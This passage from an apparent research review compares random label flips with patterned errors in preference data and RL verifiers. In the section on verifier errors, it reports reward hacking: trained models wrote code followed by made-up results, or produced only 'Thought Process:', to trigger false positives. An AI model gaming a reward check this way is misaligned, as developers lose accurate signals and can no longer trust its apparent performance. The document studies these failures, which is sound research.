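$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

The better answer loses about 5% of the time when the score difference is 3, but 45% of the time when it is 0.2. A single label is therefore almost no evidence of whether a rater erred on a close call. Finding every flip among 100,000 comparisons would require score differences of around 11.5 or more, at which the better answer would lose only about once in 100,000 times.

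Luo and colleagues' method gives each comparison a weight between 0, which reverses the label, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. When simulated errors flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, the method's win rate did not fall as noise increased. It also beat DPO trained on the unflipped labels, possibly because those labels already contained errors that the method corrected.

*RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on two human-labelled datasets and reversed every label that contradicted the model's predictions, which was 25% of the labels in a set of dialogues and 20% in a set of summaries. With the reversed labels, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on the dialogues and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. This suggests that more of the reversals were right than wrong. But a reward model trained on consistently biased labels would tend to reproduce the bias and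 leave those labels in place. The experiment didn't include random flips, so it doesn't show whether they would be easier to repair than human errors.

### Errors made by a weaker model

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used weak language models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap.

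They then compared different kinds of error at the same rate. In the simplest experiment, a language model turned science questions into lists of features. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of the features, and the student was one that used more of them, so it could reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes. The student did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with random flips at the same rate, the student did substantially better than its labels.

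A third version added random flips to the labels of one such supervisor. The student nearly matched the supervisor's accuracy before the flips but did not exceed it, so it removed the random errors and kept the patterned ones. If human labels contain both kinds, a test with random flips would measure only how well a method removes the random errors, which are easier to remove.

On full language models, Burns and colleagues also put all the errors on the longest examples, the shortest, or those where a well-trained model was least or most confident. Performance varied widely even though the error rate was the same. Models quickly learned errors on the longest examples, but under random flips their accuracy often kept improving throughout training. In an extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into the prompt, and the fraction of the performance gap recovered fell from around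 0.2 to 0.002.

Generalised cross-entropy did not improve on ordinary cross-entropy when the training labels contained the weak model's errors. A loss that encourages the strong model to be confident in its own predictions raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80% on language tasks with a large difference between the models.

These experiments compare random flips with another kind of simulated error. Burns and colleagues warn that weak models' errors may differ from human errors. Human errors could be easier for language models to imitate, because the models learn from so much human writing.

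### Wrong rewards for correct answers

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the rater with a verifier, a program or model that checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. They write the false-positive rate as $\rho^+$ and the false-negative rate as $\rho^-$. If errors are random and $r$ is the correct reward, the average reward the model receives is

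$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r.$$

Training compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, so the constant $\rho^+$ cancels. Random errors then only shrink the learning signal, multiplying it by the factor in brackets, which is 0.2 if rewards for right and wrong answers are each flipped 40% of the time.

Some models learn well even from a signal this weak. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. But even random errors can do harm. In the same study, a Llama model failed with rewards flipped on 30% of questions, and in another study, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and set-up.

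*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and patterned verifier errors on arithmetic problems. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly slowed learning. So did a verifier that rejected correct answers written in a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format. A verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word did more harm. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When it was "python", the models learned to write code followed by a made-up result, and according to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

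The initial error rate didn't predict the outcome, because the models changed that rate as they learned. A false positive that is rare at first becomes common once the model learns what triggers it. Random flips can't imitate this, because the model can't affect how often they occur. Egashira and colleagues built these errors into the verifier on purpose, but real ones can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted generic opening phrases, after which 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". But patterned errors aren't always this harmful. In another study, incomplete program tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

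Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come closest to comparing synthetic errors with human ones. They checked a mathematics dataset that earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. After removing those, they trained a model on the remaining wrong answers, which the same model had produced. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than when it was trained on correct answers. Training on random numbers did more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. The model's own wrong answers may do less harm because they still reward complete, well-formatted solutions, while random numbers reward little except lucky guesses.

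To study human errors, Zhu and Kang used a dataset of questions paired with database queries written by people. They checked 600 examples and corrected 372, or 62%. They trained five models on the original and corrected versions and tested them on a separately corrected test set. The human errors lowered accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1%. A correction designed for random reward errors did not help consistently, and it made one model's results significantly worse. It had also failed on the model-written mathematics errors, even when given the true noise rate.

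This experiment shows that real annotation errors do damage and that a remedy based on random noise can fail on them. But it has no random version of the database errors, so it can't show whether random errors at a rate of 62% would have done more or less damage. To test this, someone could take Zhu and Kang's corrected examples, replace 62% of the correct queries with queries written for other questions, and train the same five models again.
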